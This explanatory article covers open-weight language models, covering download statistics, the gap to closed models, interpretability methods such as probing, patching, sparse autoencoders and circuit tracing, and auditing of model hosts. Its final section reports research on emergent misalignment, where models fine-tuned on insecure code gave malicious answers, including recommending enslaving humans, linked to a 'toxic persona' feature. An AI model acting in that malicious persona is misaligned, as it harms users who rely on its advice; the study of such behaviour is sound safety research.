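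The size of China's lead depends on the method. Its share of downloads is 56% in Lambert and Brand's data and 41% in Hugging Face's figures for the past year. In *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found a share between these two for recently uploaded models. Longpre and colleagues put it at only 17.1% in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of the American share of 15.8%. They included image and speech models, and in this comparison they credited each download to whoever uploaded the file. If a volunteer in Berlin quantises a Qwen model and uploads it, downloads of that version count for the volunteer. They credited more than half of the downloads to individuals or online groups with no assigned country.

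Data on actual use show a sharper change. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for its ten most-used open models. Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, while Meta's fell from 37.4% to zero, which means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on OpenRouter because its customers favour models they can't easily get elsewhere.

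### Who releases open weights in late 2026

The next table lists the main developers and, for each, the most-downloaded model that made Lambert and Brand's top ten for its size, with downloads up to 23 May 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Size class | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 1–5 billion | 206.8 million |
| Meta | US | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7–9 billion | 152.4 million |
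| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-20b | 10–50 billion | 68.3 million |
| Mistral | France | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7–9 billion | 58.7 million |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | over 250 billion | 24.8 million |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi-K2.5 | over 250 billion | 11.7 million |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5-FP8 | over 250 billion | 7.9 million |

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, has no model in these lists, but its MiMo-V2-Flash took 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January 2026, a month after release. Large models tend to get fewer downloads than small ones, so Lambert and Brand also divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, had about 20 times as many downloads as its tenth-ranked peer after six months, and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 had 9.55 times as many after three. But Interconnects' *8 plots that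 explain the state of open models*, from the same research group, describes adoption of Moonshot, Z.ai and other newcomers as quite limited.

Meta no longer publishes the weights of all its main models. Its 2026 flagship, Muse Spark (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*), is closed. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*). This brings Meta closer to Google and OpenAI, which offer some open-weight models and keep their flagships closed.

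### How far behind closed models they are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the distance between open and closed models in months. Few models have taken all the same tests, so Epoch first combines many benchmarks into one index. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch then looks at how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. If a closed model first reaches a certain capability in January and an open-weight model reaches it in April, the lag is three months.

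By this method, open-weight models trailed by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by about four months since January 2026. We can't infer much about the trend from a one-month difference. An earlier Epoch report, *How far behind are open models?* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024), compared scores on individual benchmarks and found lags of 5 to 22 months, so the choice of method matters far more than that one-month difference. Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks, which would make the lag look too short. The average is a poor guide to the lag in any one skill, such as hacking. It also covers only released models, and a closed developer may have a stronger one in-house.

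### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. The engineer argued that outsiders were overtaking Google and OpenAI, and were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The argument rested largely on LoRA, which let anyone improve a model cheaply. Thousands of people would try, and their improvements could build on one another, whereas a company that trained a new giant model from scratch would lose the improvements made to the old one. The engineer also doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good.

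It was right that models could be adapted cheaply, as the number of adapters shows. Its evidence on quality was weaker. It relied on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA 13B fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, which had scored almost as high as Google's Bard with GPT-4 as the judge. Later that month, Gudibande and colleagues showed how easily such models get high ratings for their style.

The memo's least accurate prediction was that small improvements would accumulate. Lambert and Brand's data show people leaving Mistral's models for Llama 3 and then Llama for Qwen, each time because a company had trained a better base model. Adapters for the old model do not work with the new one. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Improvements did accumulate in software such as llama.cpp, which works with each new model after some changes.

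Customers also kept paying for closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much to run. The memo was right that Google and OpenAI had no moat in the sense that they failed to keep others from building comparable models, but the rivals who came closest were mostly other companies with large budgets.

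### Volunteers, universities and companies

Volunteers did the most to make the models easy to run. They built llama.cpp and its formats, and still convert new releases within days. Some of this work is now commercial. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third among the sources of derivatives and calls it "a community account", though it is a company. Longpre and colleagues found that three accounts that mostly repackage other people's models received over 22% of recent downloads. One of these accounts serves users of LM Studio, a commercial program for running models at home.

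Universities produced much of the software that serves models to many users at once. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the scores between tokens fill a table of over a billion entries for each attention head. Earlier software wrote this table to the GPU's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention processes the table in small tiles that fit in the chip's much faster internal memory. It keeps a running maximum and total for each row, so it can compute the exact result without storing the whole table. Developing it did not require released weights. Engineers from Nvidia and Meta helped write the third version.

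vLLM came from a Berkeley group in 2023 and deals with the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. In LLaMA 13B these take about 0.8 MB per token. Earlier systems reserved space for the longest possible text, 1.7 GB for 2,048 tokens, even if the answer stopped after 300. vLLM hands out space in blocks of 16 tokens as the text grows. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the model's weights leave about 54 GB, enough for 32 full reservations or about 215 texts of 300 tokens. The Berkeley group measured two to four times the throughput of earlier systems. Open models gave them a reason to build it, since they were hosting a public demonstration of Vicuna. DeepSeek has since said that it built its own serving system on an early version of vLLM.

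None of this software makes a model much more capable, and a model gets the same score on Epoch's index whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre. Shortening the lag requires training a better model. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for the final training run of V3, the base of R1, which is 34 times what Meta used for LLaMA 7B. At rental prices, that run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. V3 also gave China the lead among open models in Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

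The download lists suggest the same division of labour. Of the 70 models in Lambert and Brand's top tens, only Pythia-160m comes from a group that began as volunteers, EleutherAI. The lists are biased against hobbyists because Lambert and Brand set out to track major original models, not adaptations of them. But original models are the relevant ones for judging who closed the gap. Well-funded developers seem to have done most of the catching up, with help from published research and perhaps from distilling closed models. Nobody has measured exactly how much each contributed, and the contributions are hard to separate because the companies also use the public software.

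### Hugging Face and Nvidia

The volunteers' main project and its main distribution site now have corporate owners. In February 2026 Gerganov and the llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face, which gave them a more secure income. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open (TNW, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*).

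Nvidia has a reason to keep that promise, because people who download models often need hardware to run them. It also has conflicts of interest. llama.cpp runs on chips from Apple and AMD, and Hugging Face's March report describes growing support for AMD and Chinese chips. Nvidia's own Nemotron models compete with others on the site, and most statistics on open models depend on Hugging Face's data. If users came to distrust Nvidia, llama.cpp's licence would let them copy the software and continue developing it elsewhere, but it would be much harder to replace Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models that many programs fetch by name.

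## What interpretability methods need from a model

Most people who download a model want to run or adapt it, but interpretability researchers want to find the internal mechanisms behind its answers. Meta had this use in mind when it wrote that restricted access held back understanding of language models. Nearly all interpretability methods read a model's activations, change them, or both, and an ordinary API allows neither.

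In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, using parallel units called heads. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total of activations called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

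### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the tense of a sentence. She runs a few thousand labelled sentences through it, saves the activations $a$ from one layer, and fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{past tense}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

is high for sentences in the past tense and low for the rest. As before, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

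If a probe trained to detect tense from a layer's activations also works on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense. But the probe only reads the activations, so it can't show that the model uses this information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the model needs no plan to produce them.

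### Activation patching

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something and see what happens. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer should be "John". Let $m$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher saves one head's output from the first run, then runs the second prompt with that output in place of the head's own. The normalised effect is

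$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{second}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the first answer. The figures in this table are invented.

| Run | $m$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 3.0 | – |
| Second prompt | −3.0 | – |
| Second prompt, head A patched | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second prompt, head B patched | −2.7 | 0.05 |
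| Second prompt, head C patched | −3.6 | −0.10 |

Head A carries most of the information that separates the two prompts, head B carries little, and head C pushes the model away from the right answer. This is causal evidence, because the two runs of the second prompt differ only in the patch. It doesn't show what head A computes. The effects of all the heads also may not add up to 1.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a variant of this method to work out how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Over 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high. The team ran the model again with three unrelated names in each prompt, copied each head's output from that run into the original run, and measured how far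 the logit difference fell. They let the copied outputs act only along chosen routes through the network, such as the direct route from a head to the final logits, to trace the mechanism backwards from the answer.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to stop later heads from attending to "John", and three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. To check that these heads copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

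The circuit also had parts that a person would be unlikely to design, such as two heads that lower the score of the correct name. When the researchers disabled the name movers, backup heads compensated, so a head can matter even if removing it changes little. The proposed circuit did better than a simpler one but failed Wang and colleagues' hardest tests.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time. The lower figure probably counts only cases where the correct name is the model's top prediction among all tokens.

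### Steering

Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activations while the model writes:

$$a' = a + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. One way to find $v$ is to average the activations on formal texts and subtract the average on casual ones. Adding it should then make the model's writing more formal. An illustration in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows a model declining to name a favourite activity because it has no personal preferences. With a set of "pirate" features switched on, it answers that it likes plundering for treasure.

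A successful experiment shows that a direction in the activations can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it that way. A large steering strength $\alpha$ can also make the text incoherent. Anyone can ask a closed model to talk like a pirate, but that doesn't show which activations are responsible.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching and steering require the researcher to choose what to change. Single neurons are often a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises, is that a model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. From the activations $x$ it computes a longer list of features $f$, then tries to rebuild the activations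 as $\hat{x}$:

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction $e_i$ that turns feature $i$ on, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that the feature adds to the reconstruction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the function $g$ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature.

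To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on billions of tokens of text and save the activations from one place in the network. They then adjust the SAE's matrices and thresholds, but not the model's weights, to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(\text{number of active features}).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The number of active features changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient and training has to use an approximate one. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has 2,304 activations per token. The smallest SAEs for this model have 16,384 features, and a typical version uses about 100 of them at a time.

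An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find, so researchers label its features afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one most, often with the help of another language model. In an example on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the phrase "I like cats" activates a feature for words related to cats. To measure how much an SAE misses, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. They caution that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

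### Circuit tracing

An SAE describes the activations at one place, but not how the model computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP with features that people can read. Transcoders also seem to be no less accurate than SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, compared the two in six matched settings and found that transcoders did about as well or slightly better.

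With a transcoder for every layer, a program can calculate how much one feature contributes to another. If feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and writes in direction $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ at the same token reads direction $e_t$, the direct effect is

$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t),$$

apart from a scaling factor. The program draws these effects as a graph from the prompt to the answer. The values are exact only while the attention patterns and the scaling stay as they were in the original run. The graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word.

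In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to study rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that it chose a rhyme in advance and wrote the rest of the line to fit. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude because it is a closed model. Hanna, at the University of Amsterdam, and Ameisen, at Anthropic, looked for similar planning in five open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

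In their first test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", it has to anticipate the word "accountant" to some degree. All five models did well when the right article was "a". When it was "an", only the largest was right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, the graphs show features for "accountant" activating features that promote an article.

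Hanna and Ameisen then set those planning features to zero, which made the models do worse on the "an" sentences they had got right. Multiplying the features by five greatly improved results on the "an" sentences the models had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change had much effect on the "a" sentences, probably because "a" is the default. The effects shrank when the researchers froze all the other features, which suggests that the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" largely through intermediate steps rather than directly.

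Longer plans were rare. Given 985 opening lines of couplets, the largest Qwen model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another, the model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Qwen models seem to choose a rhyme early without preparing the rest of the line for it. Claude is probably much larger, but Anthropic has not published its size, so the comparison can't show whether size explains the difference.

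The experiments took about one day on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. They can also run, more slowly, on a GPU with 40 GB of memory. A university can afford that, although the files take up about 3 TB of disk space.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Some questions need no prompt at all. The model has one vector for each token when it reads text and another for when it scores possible next tokens, and stacking these vectors gives two matrices, $E$ and $U$. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply them by the directions that an SAE feature reads and writes:

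$$\text{input scores} = E\,e_i, \qquad \text{output scores} = U\,\text{norm}(d_i).$$

The input scores show which tokens tend to turn the feature on, and the output scores show which next tokens it promotes. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the words with the highest output scores include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled". The method requires a trained SAE, but applying it doesn't require running text through the model.

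By their criteria, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B promote a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on thresholds they chose by inspecting the results, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features recognise particular input tokens and few promote particular outputs. The balance reverses in later layers, and more than half of the features in the last layer promote a coherent group.

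Liu and Deng checked these predictions by running the models. In each layer they tested, they sampled 100 such features and removed them one at a time, each on a text that strongly activated it. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the sampled feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the sampled features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. Features without a clear group of tokens may still be important, because some of them influence where the next layer attends.

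### Which methods work with which access

| Method | Text alone | Text and token probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers to different prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring the preference for one token over another | Roughly, by repeated sampling | Yes, if the API reports both tokens | Yes |
| Probing | No | No | Yes |
| Activation patching | No | No | Yes |
| Steering | No | No | Yes |
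| Training or using an SAE | No | No | Yes |
| Circuit tracing | No | No | Yes |
| Weight-based analysis | No | No | Yes |

An outsider could use a closed model's token probabilities to measure how much more likely it is to produce "Mary" than "John". This gives the difference between the two tokens' logits, which equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. But finding the attention heads responsible requires access to the model's internals.

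Researchers can get this access without downloading the model if whoever hosts it runs their experiments for them. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes this arrangement for open-weight models. NNsight is a programming library for specifying which activations to read or change, and NDIF is a service that can carry out those instructions on its own GPUs. This helps people who cannot afford the hardware for a large model. A developer of closed models could offer the same service, but it would risk exposing trade secrets.

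### Shared tools

Open weights let researchers share tools as well as results, because everyone can work on the same model. Wang and colleagues published their code in a project called Easy-Transformer, which became the library TransformerLens. It gives each activation in a model a standard name, so a few lines of code can read or replace it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still lists TransformerLens among the software for experiments on Gemma 2 2B, along with SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs.

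Training SAEs takes a lot of computation, so sharing them spares other researchers from repeating the work. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is about a million gigabytes). The project used over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues noted that many earlier SAEs for modern models were trained on proprietary models, which made it hard for others to build on the work.

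Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it. On Neuronpedia, a public website, people can look up a feature and see the texts that activate it without writing code. Hanna and colleagues released the circuit-tracer library in 2025, along with the Qwen3 transcoders used in the planning study.

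The same tools let researchers check one another's claims. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used public SAEs and labels to test whether a feature's label still fits when the text changes language, script or wording. It repeated the tests on three sizes of Gemma 3 and on Llama 3.1 8B. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes the more damaging criticism that if a model with random weights can score as well as a trained one, a good score is little evidence that SAE features reflect anything the model learned.

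The tools cover only fairly small models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used public transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the largest of which was Gemma 3 27B. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about a hundred times as large. The paper also argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar case for the units inside the MLPs. If these papers are right, researchers could study larger models without training a transcoder for each one. They may need to, because Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made basic research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

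### What researchers do with open and closed models

The fullest survey of how researchers use open weights is *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) searched for papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open model families in the title or abstract. They reviewed about 550 of the most cited and kept 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They sorted the uses into eight categories, and a paper could fall into several.

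| Use | Needs weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | 67% |
| Examining internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Always | 27% |
| Other modifications | Always | 16% |
| Continued pre-training | Always | 8% |
| Combining models | Always | 8% |
| Testing hardware | Always | 1% |
| Prompting | No | Not counted |

Five of the eight uses are possible only with weights. Fine-tuning and examination mostly need them because closed models offer only limited versions of both. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted a data file of up to 512 MB and reported only the training error, test error and training accuracy. OpenAI halved the limit from 1 GB during the project, which shows the risk of building research on a service that someone else controls.

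The percentages do not show how common each use is in research as a whole, because Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed weights and discarded those that only prompted an open model. The categories are also debatable in places. One of their examples of modification appears to be FlashAttention, which did not depend on released weights.

This selection affects their findings on closed models less, because the researchers kept any paper that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 in any way. All 129 of these papers used prompting, and none used fine-tuning. The researchers searched separately for examples of fine-tuning through an API and found eight papers, all on OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The sample seems to have missed in-house work such as Anthropic's 2024 study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so it mainly shows what people without access to the weights can do.

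## How hidden implementations limit what outsiders can learn

Researchers who prompt a closed model can see its answers, but they may not know exactly which system they tested. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) divides this difficulty into problems of versioning, credit assignment and information restriction. It concludes that closed models, as companies now offer them, are unsuitable for most research that aims to evaluate, compare or explain models.

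### Versioning

A developer can change a closed model without changing its name, or withdraw it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues report that accuracy at telling whether a number is prime differed by up to 60% between versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton noticed that the original test contained only primes. When they tried other numbers, they found that GPT-4 had mostly answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, whatever the number. This change made GPT-4 seem much worse at mathematics, but it had probably never been good at the task. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so outsiders can't repeat either test on them.

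A downloaded copy avoids this problem, but it may still give different answers to the same request. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions to 1,000 identical requests, even with random sampling turned off. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the rounding in the calculation. Someone who runs the model privately can at least control and record these conditions.

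Unannounced changes may be uncommon over short periods. Parikh compared 14 models' most common one-word answers with those from weeks to three months earlier, and they matched on 89% of questions. Two halves of a single day's answers matched on only 84%, so there was no sign of drift. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, found 16 models stable over seven weeks. Such coarse checks could still miss a change in the particular skill a researcher is studying.

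### Credit assignment

The language model is often only one part of the system behind an API. The developer may add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), filters, web search, a calculator or a hidden reasoning stage. If the system gets a sum right, the answer may have come from the calculator rather than the model.

Parikh's billing records give an idea of how much an outsider may be missing. He sent the question "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter, without adding a system prompt. He was billed for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7, a gap too large to be explained by differences in how models split text into tokens. Grok's surplus was the same for every message, and from the second request on, 1,152 of the tokens came from a cache of text the system had already processed. Grok was therefore probably receiving about 900 words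 of fixed text before each question. Parikh could not read this text or tell whether it came from Grok's developer or from OpenRouter. A researcher who compared Grok's answers with those of an open model would also be measuring the effect of this text.

A bill that covers only the user's own text does not rule out added text. GPT-5 and three of its successors gave the correct date although the bill covered only the 11 tokens of the question, so they must have received the date some other way.

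A researcher who downloads the weights can run the model without any of these additions and choose the rule for picking each token. This isolates the model, but it is less useful for learning how a commercial chatbot treats its users, who talk to the whole system.

### Information restriction

In one of Michaelov and colleagues' examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something else. Does the model "know" that leaves would work and water would not? Neither word is the likeliest continuation, so the model's answer may be "clothes", which doesn't help. The informative test is whether

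$$p(\text{leaves} \mid \text{story}) > p(\text{water} \mid \text{story}).$$

A researcher who has the weights can get the probabilities of both words from one run. Suppose "water" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the other word 1 in 1,000. A researcher who receives only text would need about 100,000 samples to see "water" once. Some APIs report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but those may not include either word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that lets users look up the probability of whichever token they choose, as GPT-3 once did.

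Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, because the model also has to interpret the question. Earlier research suggests that this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it could make closed models look better than they are. Similarly, a model asked to rate the certainty of a medical diagnosis can write "90%", but this may not match the probability it assigned to the answer.

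### What closed models can be used for

The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdict on each research goal.

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
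| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

A closed model is enough for the first two goals because a single success achieves them. A valid mathematical proof, for example, stays valid after the company withdraws the model that produced it. Closed models are also the right choice for studying how AI affects the public, because they are the systems that hundreds of millions of people use. One documented harmful answer can matter even if nobody can reproduce it.

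How much a hidden implementation limits evaluation and comparison depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A hospital choosing between two services wants to know how the complete systems perform, including their hidden prompts. Michaelov and colleagues accept this kind of comparison as long as the versions stay fixed. Their argument is strongest against claims about why one model does better than another, since the reason may lie outside the model.

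### When the host of an open model changes it

Many people use open-weight models through an API because they lack the hardware to run them, so they too depend on a hidden implementation. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether hosting companies were really serving Meta's Llama models. They sent the same prompts to each endpoint (one company's service for one model) and to their own copy of the weights. In the main test, the models continued 25 Wikipedia extracts about ten times each.

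The test scores the similarity $k$ of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same character. If $P$ stands for answers from the reference copy and $Q$ for answers from the endpoint, the distance between them is

$$\overline{k(P,P')} + \overline{k(Q,Q')} - 2\,\overline{k(P,Q)},$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs. If both sets come from the same model, mixed pairs are as similar as matched pairs and the distance is about zero. Suppose the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.30 within the reference answers, 0.36 within the endpoint's and 0.31 between the two sets. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.36 − 0.62 = 0.04. To find out whether chance could produce such a distance, a program repeats the calculation many times on answers that all come from the reference copy.

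In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints failed. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights, so ordinary 16-bit storage did not count against it. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says no company saw the results before publication.

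When an endpoint fails Gao and colleagues' test, the result does not show why. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on five small models, varying only the system prompt. The test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases, including three where the system prompt was a single space. *AgentProv* also found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints departed from the model's official chat template, the standard text and markers that surround a user's message. Some of the 11 endpoints may therefore have used Meta's weights with a different prompt or template. *DiFR* (2025) found that hosts of Llama 3.1 8B diverged from a 16-bit reference by varying amounts, and gives heavy quantisation and harmless template differences as possible reasons.

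Later evidence suggests that hosts rarely substitute a different model outright. Parikh recorded how 94 models answered 96 requests such as "Name a poet", then put the same requests to 96 endpoints for 13 open models. At 92 endpoints, the answers matched the advertised model. One endpoint, advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was almost certainly running Google's Gemma 4 31B. Its answers usually identified the model as Gemma, and three test messages were counted as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as at Gemma's own hosts. Real Maverick endpoints counted 15, 40 and 21. The company running the endpoint replied that it was serving Meta's model but did not address the token counts. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter's default routing seems to have sent four of ten Maverick requests to this endpoint.

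Another of the four mismatches probably came from running the right model, Kimi K2.5, with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two, one of which was on Mistral's own API.

Smaller differences are more common than substitutions. At 22 of the 96 endpoints, answers differed measurably from those of other hosts of the same model, but 18 of those 22 endpoints still matched the advertised model. Identity tests can miss quantisation. *KBF* compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of GLM-4.7 from five hosts with the developer's full-precision version, and all passed.

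Gao and colleagues could test the hosts because anyone can download Llama and run a reference copy. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from the official version on two benchmarks, but outsiders have to assume that OpenAI's own API serves the model it advertises. A hosting company can still be unreliable when the weights are public, but customers can check its output against a copy they run themselves.

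### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have studied one discovery at three levels of access, so it is a useful test of what each level allows. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of those answers recommended enslaving humans. The group called this emergent misalignment and also found it in an open-weight Qwen model. Hosted fine-tuning let them discover the behaviour but not see what had changed inside GPT-4o.

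OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's internal activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on these activations, using part of the model's pre-training data. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. Among the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, they used steering to find ten that strongly affected misalignment. The most powerful, which they named "toxic persona", activates on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

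This suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters in pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad answers then makes the model more likely to play one, because playing such a character makes those answers more likely. The team also gathered evidence that only insiders could collect, by repeating the experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training and reading o3-mini's private reasoning. That reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" after training that rewarded insecure code. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the standard test found no misalignment.

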